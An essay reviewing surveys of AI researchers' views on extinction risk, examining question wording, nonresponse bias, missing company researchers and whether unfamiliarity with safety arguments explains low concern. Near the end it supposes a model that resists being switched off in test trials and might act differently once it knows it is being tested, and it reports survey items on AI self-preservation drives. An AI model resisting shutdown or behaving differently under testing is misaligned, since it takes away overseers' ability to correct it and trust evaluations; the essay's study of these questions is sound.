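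Their median answers about extinction did not change. In 2022, AI Impacts asked three questions about such outcomes, and the medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. A year later, the same three questions had the same medians, and a new fourth question had a median of 5%. Researchers seem to have become convinced in that time that powerful AI was closer, but not that it was more dangerous. The main question has no deadline, so someone who now expects powerful AI in 2047 instead of 2060 need not change their estimate of the risk, unless they think people would have used those 13 years to make AI safe.

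The comparison is weakened because AI Impacts also went from two venues to six between these rounds and so asked a different mix of people. AI Impacts reports that the wider pool gave similar answers about existential risk. The survey also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of everything else that happened in those months.

From 2023 to 2024 the pattern reversed. The date moved by only five years, while the median risk doubled. The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The share must have been below half on the general question, since the median there was 5%. By December 2024 it was 51% across the three versions. The median therefore doubled because the share giving at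 least 10% rose by at least one or two percentage points and at most 13. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, and is probably a fairer measure of how much opinion changed.

### Surveys with other questions

In a 2025 study, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, according to Portfolio, which appears to contradict AI Impacts' own survey. AI Impacts considers the UCL method worse than its own on most counts. It says that the response rate was 4%, that a fifth of the completed questionnaires were apparently excluded, and that the UCL team didn't explain how it chose the population. As a rival surveyor, AI Impacts has reasons to be critical, but anyone can check the response rate, which matters a great deal in interpreting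 the 3% figure.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgments of 272 international experts and sets the threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts also rated who should act on each risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides that responsibility into an obligation to act, the capability to act and a part in causing the harm.

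Two summaries of this study are in circulation, and they differ more than they seem to. In one, the experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In the other, which NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* printed, they saw a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next five years unless people introduce more safeguards. Suppose that 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them happens is then

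1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or 85%. If the 18 are largely different descriptions of the same few disasters, the total could be barely above 10%. The truth must lie between these, since a race between companies, for example, would make several of the other risks worse at once. Anyone who quotes "10%" from the MIT study should therefore say whether they mean one risk or all of them together.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the members as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, policy experts and key technical staff at frontier companies. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Many of its questions have a date attached, so it can later check who was right. Portfolio reports that the median expert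 so far expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do, but more than the public does. Experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%.

In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. That is far above MIT's threshold of one million and far below extinction. Bloomberg called the institute's polling the best attempt at such forecasts that it knew of. According to the Greek version on Insider.gr, Bloomberg's own view was that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high.

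### How the results can all be true

Among 100 researchers who resemble the respondents of December 2024, 51 would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If all 100 were asked, without a list of options, what worries them most about AI, three would say extinction and the rest would say misinformation, job losses, surveillance and so on. These results are consistent because a person can give a probability for every outcome they can think of but can name only one main worry.

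The same pattern appears within the AI Impacts survey alone. When respondents rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said the same of dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, of authoritarian control and of rising inequality. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. Deepfakes already exist, so a researcher can treat their harm as certain and near, and reasonably mention them before something that has a one-in-ten chance of happening at an unknown date.

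A skeptic could make the stronger objection that a 10% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and it is hard to imagine misinformation doing damage on that scale. So either the respondents don't rank their worries by expected deaths, or they don't quite believe the probability they gave. I suspect each explanation applies to some respondents, but only the second is a problem for the survey.

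AI Impacts has some evidence against the idea that these figures are careless first answers. Careless answers should shrink when people think them over, but respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar but somewhat higher figures than those who had thought little about them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who were already worried are more likely to have kept thinking. A better test would put both questions to the same people, the open one first, and then ask those who wrote 10% but named misinformation to explain why. Their explanations would be more useful for a shared baseline than another median.

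The Delphi result is compatible with all this because it covers different events. Somebody might give a 10% chance to a $100 billion loss by 2030, 3% to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and 1% to extinction at any time. With those same estimates, that person would look alarmed in the MIT study and calm in the AI Impacts survey.

### Wording

The largest framing effect in the AI Impacts series is in the dates respondents give. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for full automation of labor should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. In December 2024, respondents put high-level machine intelligence at 2042 and full automation of labor at 2098, 56 years later. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of the two questions, so differences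 between the groups can't explain the gap. Portfolio reports that the team does not know why the gap is so large, although the definitions and how the questions are asked probably contribute.

The gap between answers to the two nearly equivalent questions has narrowed, from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. It is still about three times as large as the shift in the headline date over eight years of AI progress, from 2061 to 2042. People can accurately cite the same survey for 2042 if they want to sound urgent or for 2098 if they want to sound relaxed.

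Some of the precision in these dates also comes from the analysts. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and that both steps take judgment. Suppose one respondent gives 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and the only other respondent gives 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2100. There are two valid ways to find when the group reaches 50%. Averaging their probabilities gives 2040, while averaging the years in which each of them reaches 50% gives 2065.

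The extinction questions show a similar but smaller effect. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% when the question specified people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the general version. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction by all routes together. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to picture. AI Impacts deserves credit for using several wordings and publishing the differences.

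In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 survey, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for the odds as "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, the median was about 750,000 times lower, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* pointed out on a forum in November 2025. That is roughly 1 in 15 million.

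Grace replies that, as far as she knows, the effect has been found only once, and that nobody knows which of the two formats gives better answers. She adds that someone with 0.0001% in mind would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that a great many respondents wrote 10% or more. This rules out rounding as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that respondents had no settled figure and were influenced by whatever the question offered, whether a scale from 0 to 100 or the odds of being struck by lightning. AI Impacts could test this fairly cheaply by giving a random fifth of its next respondents the "1 in X" version.

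### The panel's "23%"

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists what share of their fellow panelists would, in 2030, pick each scenario of AI progress as the closest match to reality. Its first report on LEAP instead presented the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, stating that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress.

Institutes ask indirectly because a scenario several paragraphs long never comes true in every detail, so someone has to judge which scenario fits best. But the answer is not a probability. Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that everyone will recognize it if it happens. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but knows that 23% of her colleagues call every new model a revolution. Both write down 23%, though only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

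A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the problem, and the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute fully corrected its report within days. The report now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. Anyone who copied the original sentence before November 21, 2025 may still be presenting a forecast of panelists' opinions as a forecast of AI progress.

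### Who asks, and what they put in people's heads

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the 2023 survey may have leaned toward an alarmist view. Critics point to the project's funding and the prominence of extinction in the questions.

Grace answers the concern about money by saying that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the funding goes to respondents, at $50 each, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some to please the funder. I find this convincing about funding, but it doesn't address the more likely problem, which is the team's shared outlook. A team that already thinks extinction matters will write several questions about it without a funder's prompting, and a team at another institute might have written several about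 surveillance.

The survey's design is better evidence than the motives of the people who run it. Before launching it, the team had test subjects think aloud while they answered, to see how they understood the questions. Half of the respondents also read about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. But people who have never considered extinction will still give a number when asked about it directly. In 2023 at least 95% of respondents answered each of the two types of question that mentioned it, and many of them would presumably never have brought it up themselves. The UCL question has the opposite defect, because a person who mentions only one worry may have others nearly as strong. We need both kinds of question to learn how concern is spread.

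Headlines have also distorted the result by shortening "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". A respondent who puts 1% on extinction and 9% on a world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future will write 10%. Grace lists this among the survey's real limitations. She says there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

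### The nine in ten who did not answer

For the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Low response is normal for surveys of this size. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but around 10% could be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The answers may still be unrepresentative.

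The worst case is easy to work out. Let *r* be the share of invited researchers who replied, *s* the share of those who gave 10% or more, and *u* the unknown share who would have done so among the rest. The share among everyone invited is then

*P* = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *u*.

With *r* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.51 this becomes 0.051 + 0.90 × *u*. If nobody who stayed silent would have given 10% or more, *u* is 0 and *P* is about 5%. If all of them would have, *u* is 1 and *P* is about 95%. So the replies on their own are compatible with a field in which such concern is rare and with one in which it is nearly universal. (The UCL survey does no better. With 4% responding and 3% of them naming existential risk, the share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.)

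To narrow this range, we have to say something about why people reply. Reaching the 5% end would require every single worried researcher to have answered, along with only about one in nineteen of the others. A milder assumption is that worried researchers were *k* times as likely to answer as the rest. The true share is then

*P* = *s* / (*s* + *k* × (1 − *s*)).

For *k* = 2 this gives 34%, and for *k* = 3 it gives 26%. If worried researchers were half as likely to answer as others, it gives 68%. In the discussion of the 2023 round under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader considered a threefold effect, which would have cut the share who put the risk at 10% or more from 40% to about 20%. He thought that was implausibly large, and said even a twofold effect would surprise him, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI.

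That vague invitation is the first of AI Impacts' checks, and a survey of a Harvard audience shows why it matters. Before a public event on AI existential risk, the organizers put an adapted version of the general AI Impacts question to people who had chosen to come. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other possible reasons for the difference, including slightly changed wording and the two years between the surveys, but self-selection is surely a large part of it. An AI Impacts invitation that mentioned extinction might have attracted a similar group.

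People could still have learned the survey's topic after opening it. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction does not come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Grace works through the worst case here too. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question was less concerned than everyone who answered, the true medians would be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, both of which are still 5%.

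Enthusiasts for AI safety probably do answer more often, since some of them know the survey and look forward to it. AI Impacts estimates an upper limit on their number from the 10.3% of respondents who said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. If the same share held in the latest round and all of them gave 10% or more, removing them would lower the share of respondents who gave 10% or more from 51% to about 45%.

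The check I find most persuasive looks only at the 2023 respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning they had at most discussed it a few times. Grace's team found that their median was also 5%. If fear of extinction had driven people to take part, those who had barely thought about it should have given much lower numbers. This check can't rule out that some researchers stay away because they think such surveys are nonsense. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to say why. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned fears about the consequences of such research, such as encouraging calls to slow AI down. Grace guesses from a tiny informal poll that people like this make up at most a tenth of those who don't reply. If all of them would have answered below 10%, the 51% would drop to about 46%.

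Her team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women answered at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about one in ten of those invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia answered at 84% of the average rate, and those who did answer saw a higher risk. A sample balanced by where researchers took their first degree might therefore show slightly more concern.

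Nearly all of these checks come from the 2023 round, when 15% of those invited took part, and the drop to 10% could have changed who answered. Checks of this kind also can't give an exact figure. Still, the two ends of the full range would require behavior for which there is no sign in the data, and the identifiable biases each shift the result by only a few points. I think a fair estimate is that between about a third and two thirds of publishing researchers put the risk at 10% or more, which allows for a twofold effect in either direction. Even the lower end, which someone who thinks the whole survey is tilted toward alarm can accept, would mean that a view often described as fringe is common in the profession.

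### Missing company researchers

Frontier developers publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. AI Impacts acknowledges this, according to Portfolio. In 2023, respondents from industry and from universities both had medians of at least 5%, but "industry" includes many companies that have never trained a frontier model.

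Some evidence suggests that the missing people think differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the most capable systems for their own use.

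The gap probably changes the headline number only slightly. If frontier companies employed one in twenty of the researchers AI Impacts wants to represent, and every one of them gave 10% or more, including them would raise the 51% to about 53%. The omission still matters because some people would give these researchers extra weight for seeing new models first, while others would discount their views because of who pays them, and neither group currently has a proper sample of their answers.

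The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. But Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview and that safety team members are overrepresented. Nobody has published a survey in which an outsider who could promise anonymity asked a frontier developer's entire research staff the AI Impacts question.

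## Testing whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Some safety researchers believe that colleagues who worry little about AI have never studied the arguments for worrying, while skeptics believe that people fear AI because they know too little about how it works. If either explanation were right, a shared baseline would be easier to build, since giving people a reading list takes less effort than most ways of changing minds.

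The most direct test of the safety researchers' explanation is Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and 111 answered. About ten were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a program for people starting out in AI safety, which also funded the study.

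Some of the results probably come from even fewer people. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, 66.3% were academics and 16.3% worked in industry. These percentages don't match whole numbers of people out of 111, but they fit 8, 57 and 14 out of 86. Every average for the safety group is a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that the averages come from seven people.

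Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average rating for seven of them. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
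| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
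| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this cluster "AI as a controllable tool". The other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the belief that advanced AIs will develop drives of their own with the view that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field grouped opinions and did not sort people into two camps. The average academic was within 0.4 of the neutral midpoint on six of the nine statements, which looks more like indecision than membership of either camp.

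### What respondents knew

Field also asked how well respondents knew several terms, including instrumental convergence. Of the respondents, 21% said they knew this concept well or a fair amount, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and the true share is probably higher because the 63% includes people who had heard only the name. People often repeat that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, a mistake that began in Field's own abstract.

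People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. By the same standard, 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. People who train neural networks do this routinely, even if they don't know the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents accepted the idea but barely knew the term.

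The table also counts against the unfamiliarity explanation. Safety researchers and academics differ by less than 0.4 points on the statement about drives, but the gap should be wide if people worried less because they had never encountered instrumental convergence. The groups differ by 1.6 points on whether people can always switch an AI off, and by 1.2 on whether existing methods can lead to AGI. The academics seem to find the drives fairly plausible, but they are less sure that anyone will build such a system soon or that it would be hard to stop.

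### How much familiarity accounts for

Field's main evidence for the explanation is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for, which here is

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.053.

Familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field describes unfamiliarity as "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but this figure is too small to justify "strongly". With roughly a hundred respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to almost zero.

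Some of the unexplained 95% is noise, because one question on a five-point scale measures an opinion only roughly and familiarity with one term is a poor measure of what a person has read. Better measurements might double or triple the 5%, but most of the disagreement would still need another explanation.

The handful of safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. Field's averages and the spread of the answers imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated. That explains some 16% of the variation in this opinion, three times as much as knowing the concept does. Safety researchers also know their own field's vocabulary. If being one correlates at about 0.5 with knowing this term, which is plausible, the job alone would produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated,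 which is nearly all of what Field found. Among the academics and engineers the explanation is about, knowing the term might make hardly any difference. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether it does.

Another of Field's comparisons is somewhat less vulnerable to this objection. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 on this statement, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew the concept, leaving them out raises the 15% to a little over 20%. A gap remains, but it depends on the answers of fewer than twenty people.

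A larger survey found a weaker connection. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues questioned 524 authors from NeurIPS and a similar conference, ICML, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They described AI safety broadly, as research that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Of the 284 people who answered the safety questions, 3% said they were not familiar with AI safety at all, 15% said they were very familiar with it, and 68% wanted it to have a higher priority.

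Each step up the five-point familiarity scale was associated with a 0.1-point increase in desired priority, on a scale from −2 to 2. A person who had worked on safety would score about 0.4 points higher than one who had never heard of it. Familiarity accounted for about 1.5% of the variation, and the link was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. When the team took background into account, men scored about half a point lower, a larger difference than that between the two ends of the familiarity scale. Wanting more safety research is not the same as fearing a catastrophe, and because two thirds were already in favor, familiarity had limited room to increase support.

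Other surveys found a similar pattern to Field's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% of students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree (*p* = 0.005). Because these were classes in AI, any effect they had on concern came from learning about the technology rather than from studying arguments about its dangers.

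### Three ways to get the same correlation

Suppose three researchers all know instrumental convergence well and all worry about AI. The first became worried by reading about it. The second became worried when she watched a new model do a week of her work in an afternoon, and that worry led her to read about the danger. The third has long expected current methods to reach human-level AI within ten years, which gives him reason both to read about the danger and to worry. All three would give Field the same answers, even though reading caused only the first researcher's concern.

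An experiment can distinguish between these explanations. If reading causes concern, researchers randomly assigned a text should become more worried than those assigned something else. If concern leads people to read, assigned reading should have little effect. If an expectation about AI progress causes both the reading and the concern, a text about goals and drives should have little effect unless it also changes that expectation. In Field's table, safety researchers were much more willing than the others to believe that existing methods can produce AGI, which is some reason to take the last explanation seriously.

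Field ran a small experiment of this kind within the survey. After rating the nine statements, each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. The first text was an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment. The second came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about powerful technologies in general. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a dramatic near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

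Concern rose slightly, but not enough for Field to conclude that the readings had an effect. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, yet the alarming texts and the ordinary news article led to similar answers. Field suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to revise their beliefs.

A simpler explanation is that the experiment was small. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the part after the reading, or about 22 for each text. Assuming the change in people's answers between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, two texts would have to differ by about 0.6 points for an experiment of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gap between academics and safety researchers on whether risks are overstated is 1.7 points. Field's result makes it unlikely that five minutes of reading closes most of that gap, but the experiment could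 easily have missed an effect that closes a fifth of it.

Some respondents also explained what they disliked. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending trend lines, pointing out that Moore's law, extended far enough, would predict transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. This reader understood the argument and had a reason to reject it, so they might be persuaded by better evidence about the trend, but probably not by reading the same argument again.

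### Conversations

Longer conversations may do more than short texts. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates spent 40 to 60 minutes with each of 97 AI researchers, presenting arguments for worrying about advanced AI and discussing their objections. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. (Field later took the nine survey statements from objections in 42 of these interviews.) *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% of AI alignment.

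The researchers still disagreed about the arguments after Gates explained them. Those who rejected the argument about alignment said, for instance, that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that people would test systems before using them, or that perfect alignment is unnecessary. Those who rejected the argument about instrumental convergence most often said that designers would choose goals that avoid the problem, or that humans or other AIs would supervise the system. These are serious positions, and LeCun and others still defend versions of them.

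Five to six months later, Gates wrote to the researchers again, and 95% of those contacted replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. However, they were answering the person who had interviewed them, and the question did not ask which way their beliefs had moved. Gates also had no comparison group, so we don't know how many similar researchers changed their minds that summer without an interview.

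In a companion analysis, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for what predicts how a researcher responds. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. Believing that AGI will arrive at all seemed close to a requirement for concern, which supports the idea that expectations about progress come first. Months before ChatGPT, 22% of the interviewees said that humanity would never build AGI. Of the 30 who said so at any point, nine gave a possible date for it elsewhere in the same conversation. Neither when researchers expected AGI nor what they thought of the arguments predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect.

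In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Collin Burns also had 28 machine-learning researchers, all conference authors, rate several introductions to AI safety by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. They gave the highest ratings to a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, and the lowest to essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith that people in the AI safety community admire. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

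These ratings give little evidence of whether the texts persuaded researchers. Commenters on the study pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers could like it without accepting anything controversial. One commenter thought the complaints about speculation were really about status, and proposed printing the same texts under different authors' names. Gates agreed that status probably matters but did not expect to have the money or enough access to researchers to test it. The experiment would still be worth doing because it would show whether skeptics object to the argument or to the people who usually make it.

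### An evening at Harvard

The strongest measured change followed the Harvard event on AI existential risk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the band around 50% to the band around 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

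Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine (60%) raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven (22%) raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if unfamiliarity keeps concern down.

The answers from before the talk fit the unfamiliarity explanation less well. Familiarity had no significant connection with the self-selected audience's estimates at that point, and after the talk the less familiar people gave higher estimates. The organizers asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour with Soares may have changed people's idea of how much they had known.

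The study cannot separate teaching from persuasion. Soares was both the main speaker and a co-author of the paper, which acknowledges that the audience may have felt social pressure to report higher risks. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than in any other group. An hour with LeCun might have moved the same people just as far in the other direction and made them just as confident. If so, the results would show that newcomers tend to move toward the views of whoever has just spoken to them, not that they learned something that settles the question.

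### Courses and conference rules

Courses last much longer than talks, but the people who take them have usually chosen the subject. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* describes a summer course that paid undergraduates and was meant to prepare them for safety research. Students first learned machine learning and deep learning from MIT, University of Michigan and New York University lectures, then watched lectures on safety by Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley. This order addresses the skeptics' complaint, because students learn how the systems work before they hear why the systems might be dangerous. The organizers surveyed the students who finished, who had to respond to receive their last payment. Their answers can show whether they liked the course, but not whether it would change the mind of someone who would never have applied.

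A classroom experiment in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) got closer to measuring an effect on concern. Students rated their concern about possible uses of generative AI before and after filling in one of three official questionnaires about such a use. The questionnaires, from Microsoft and from American and Canadian government bodies, are meant to help an organization think through the harm a system might do. Of 38 students, 15 became more concerned, four changed in some other way and 19 gave the same rating. Working through the questions was apparently enough to raise some students' concern without anyone arguing with them, although some may have guessed what their teachers hoped to see, and the study had no group that filled in an unrelated form.

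In 2020 NeurIPS tried something similar on a much larger scale, requiring authors for the first time to submit a statement on the wider impact of their work. Zhang and colleagues describe how it also sent some papers to ethics advisers and rejected four on ethical grounds. Their survey shows that the profession was already fairly open to such measures, with 59% agreeing that research institutions should hold a serious discussion before publishing work that might do harm. Familiarity with AI safety predicted support for such discussions more clearly than it predicted support for more safety research.

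But the survey took place the year before the rule, so it can't show whether writing the statements changed anyone's views. As a very rough check, the AI Impacts median for the worst outcomes was the same in 2022 as in 2016, so the rule had no visible effect on it. An author who has written a paragraph on biased training data has no particular reason to reconsider the risk of extinction. A fair test of the rule would measure changes in how people choose and publish their research.

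### The same argument in reverse

Field's survey also gives some support to the skeptics' version of this argument, that ignorance of machine learning can explain why safety researchers are alarmed. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with empirical machine learning, especially with harder topics such as Markov random fields, a method for representing which variables in a problem depend on one another. Anyone who accepts on this evidence that ignorance of instrumental convergence can explain why academics are calm should accept the skeptics' argument too.

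Neither is convincing here. Field's comparison rests on fewer than ten safety researchers, and Markov random fields are an older technique that reveals little about how today's language models behave. A better test would ask both groups to predict how a current model will fail on a set of practical tasks. Gates's interviews also count somewhat against the skeptics, because researchers who accepted the arguments for worrying tended to have more influential publications and to work at higher-ranked universities. (Gates compared many pairs of characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these patterns may be accidents.)

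Steinhardt offers another explanation for the gap, one that doesn't assume anyone is ignorant. In a passage that Field quotes, he contrasts an engineering approach with a philosophical one. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to grow. The philosophical approach starts from the limit of very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that would be implausible with present technology.

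Suppose a model resists being switched off in 1% of test trials. Someone who takes the engineering approach would want to know what caused the failures, whether a change in training removes them and whether the rate is rising from one model to the next. Someone who takes the philosophical approach would ask what a much more capable system would do if it had the same tendency and understood that it was being tested. Both people know the result equally well, and they could learn each other's vocabulary completely and still disagree about whether an argument about a system that doesn't exist yet should count as evidence.

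Interviews with people who know the subject suggest that this kind of disagreement is common. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. They found seven of the interviewees through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through specialist workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They gave everyone the same definitions. The academics' greater skepticism about explosive growth is therefore very unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the idea, though 25 people cannot represent the profession.

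### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would recruit a random sample of publishing AI researchers and pay them enough that even those with no interest in AI safety would take part. It would test what they know instead of asking them to rate their own familiarity. For example, researchers could explain the best arguments for high and low risk, and people who hold each view could mark the explanations without knowing who wrote them. The study would also need to record how soon each participant expects human-level AI, because expecting it soon may lead people both to read about AI safety and to worry about catastrophic risk.

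The organizers would then assign participants at random to one of three courses: the case for serious concern, the skeptics' case presented with equal skill, or an unrelated technical subject. If the first course raised concern and the second lowered it by the same amount, the organizers would have measured persuasion. The unfamiliarity explanation predicts that people who know both cases well will end up closer together in their views than people who know neither. Some participants should therefore take both of the first two courses, in random order.

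Each course should last at least a day, since Field has already tried one lasting a few minutes. Six months later, people with no connection to the teachers should ask participants the questions again, using more than one wording.

On the same assumption as before about how much answers shift, the study would need about 86 people per course to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points on Field's scale. A fourth group, taking both courses, would bring the total to 344. Field's survey took about fifteen minutes and lost more than a fifth of its respondents, so the organizers should recruit at least 440 people and probably more. A change of 0.3 points would close less than a fifth of the gap between academics and safety researchers. If a full day of good teaching could not produce even that change, unfamiliarity would be at most a minor cause of low concern.

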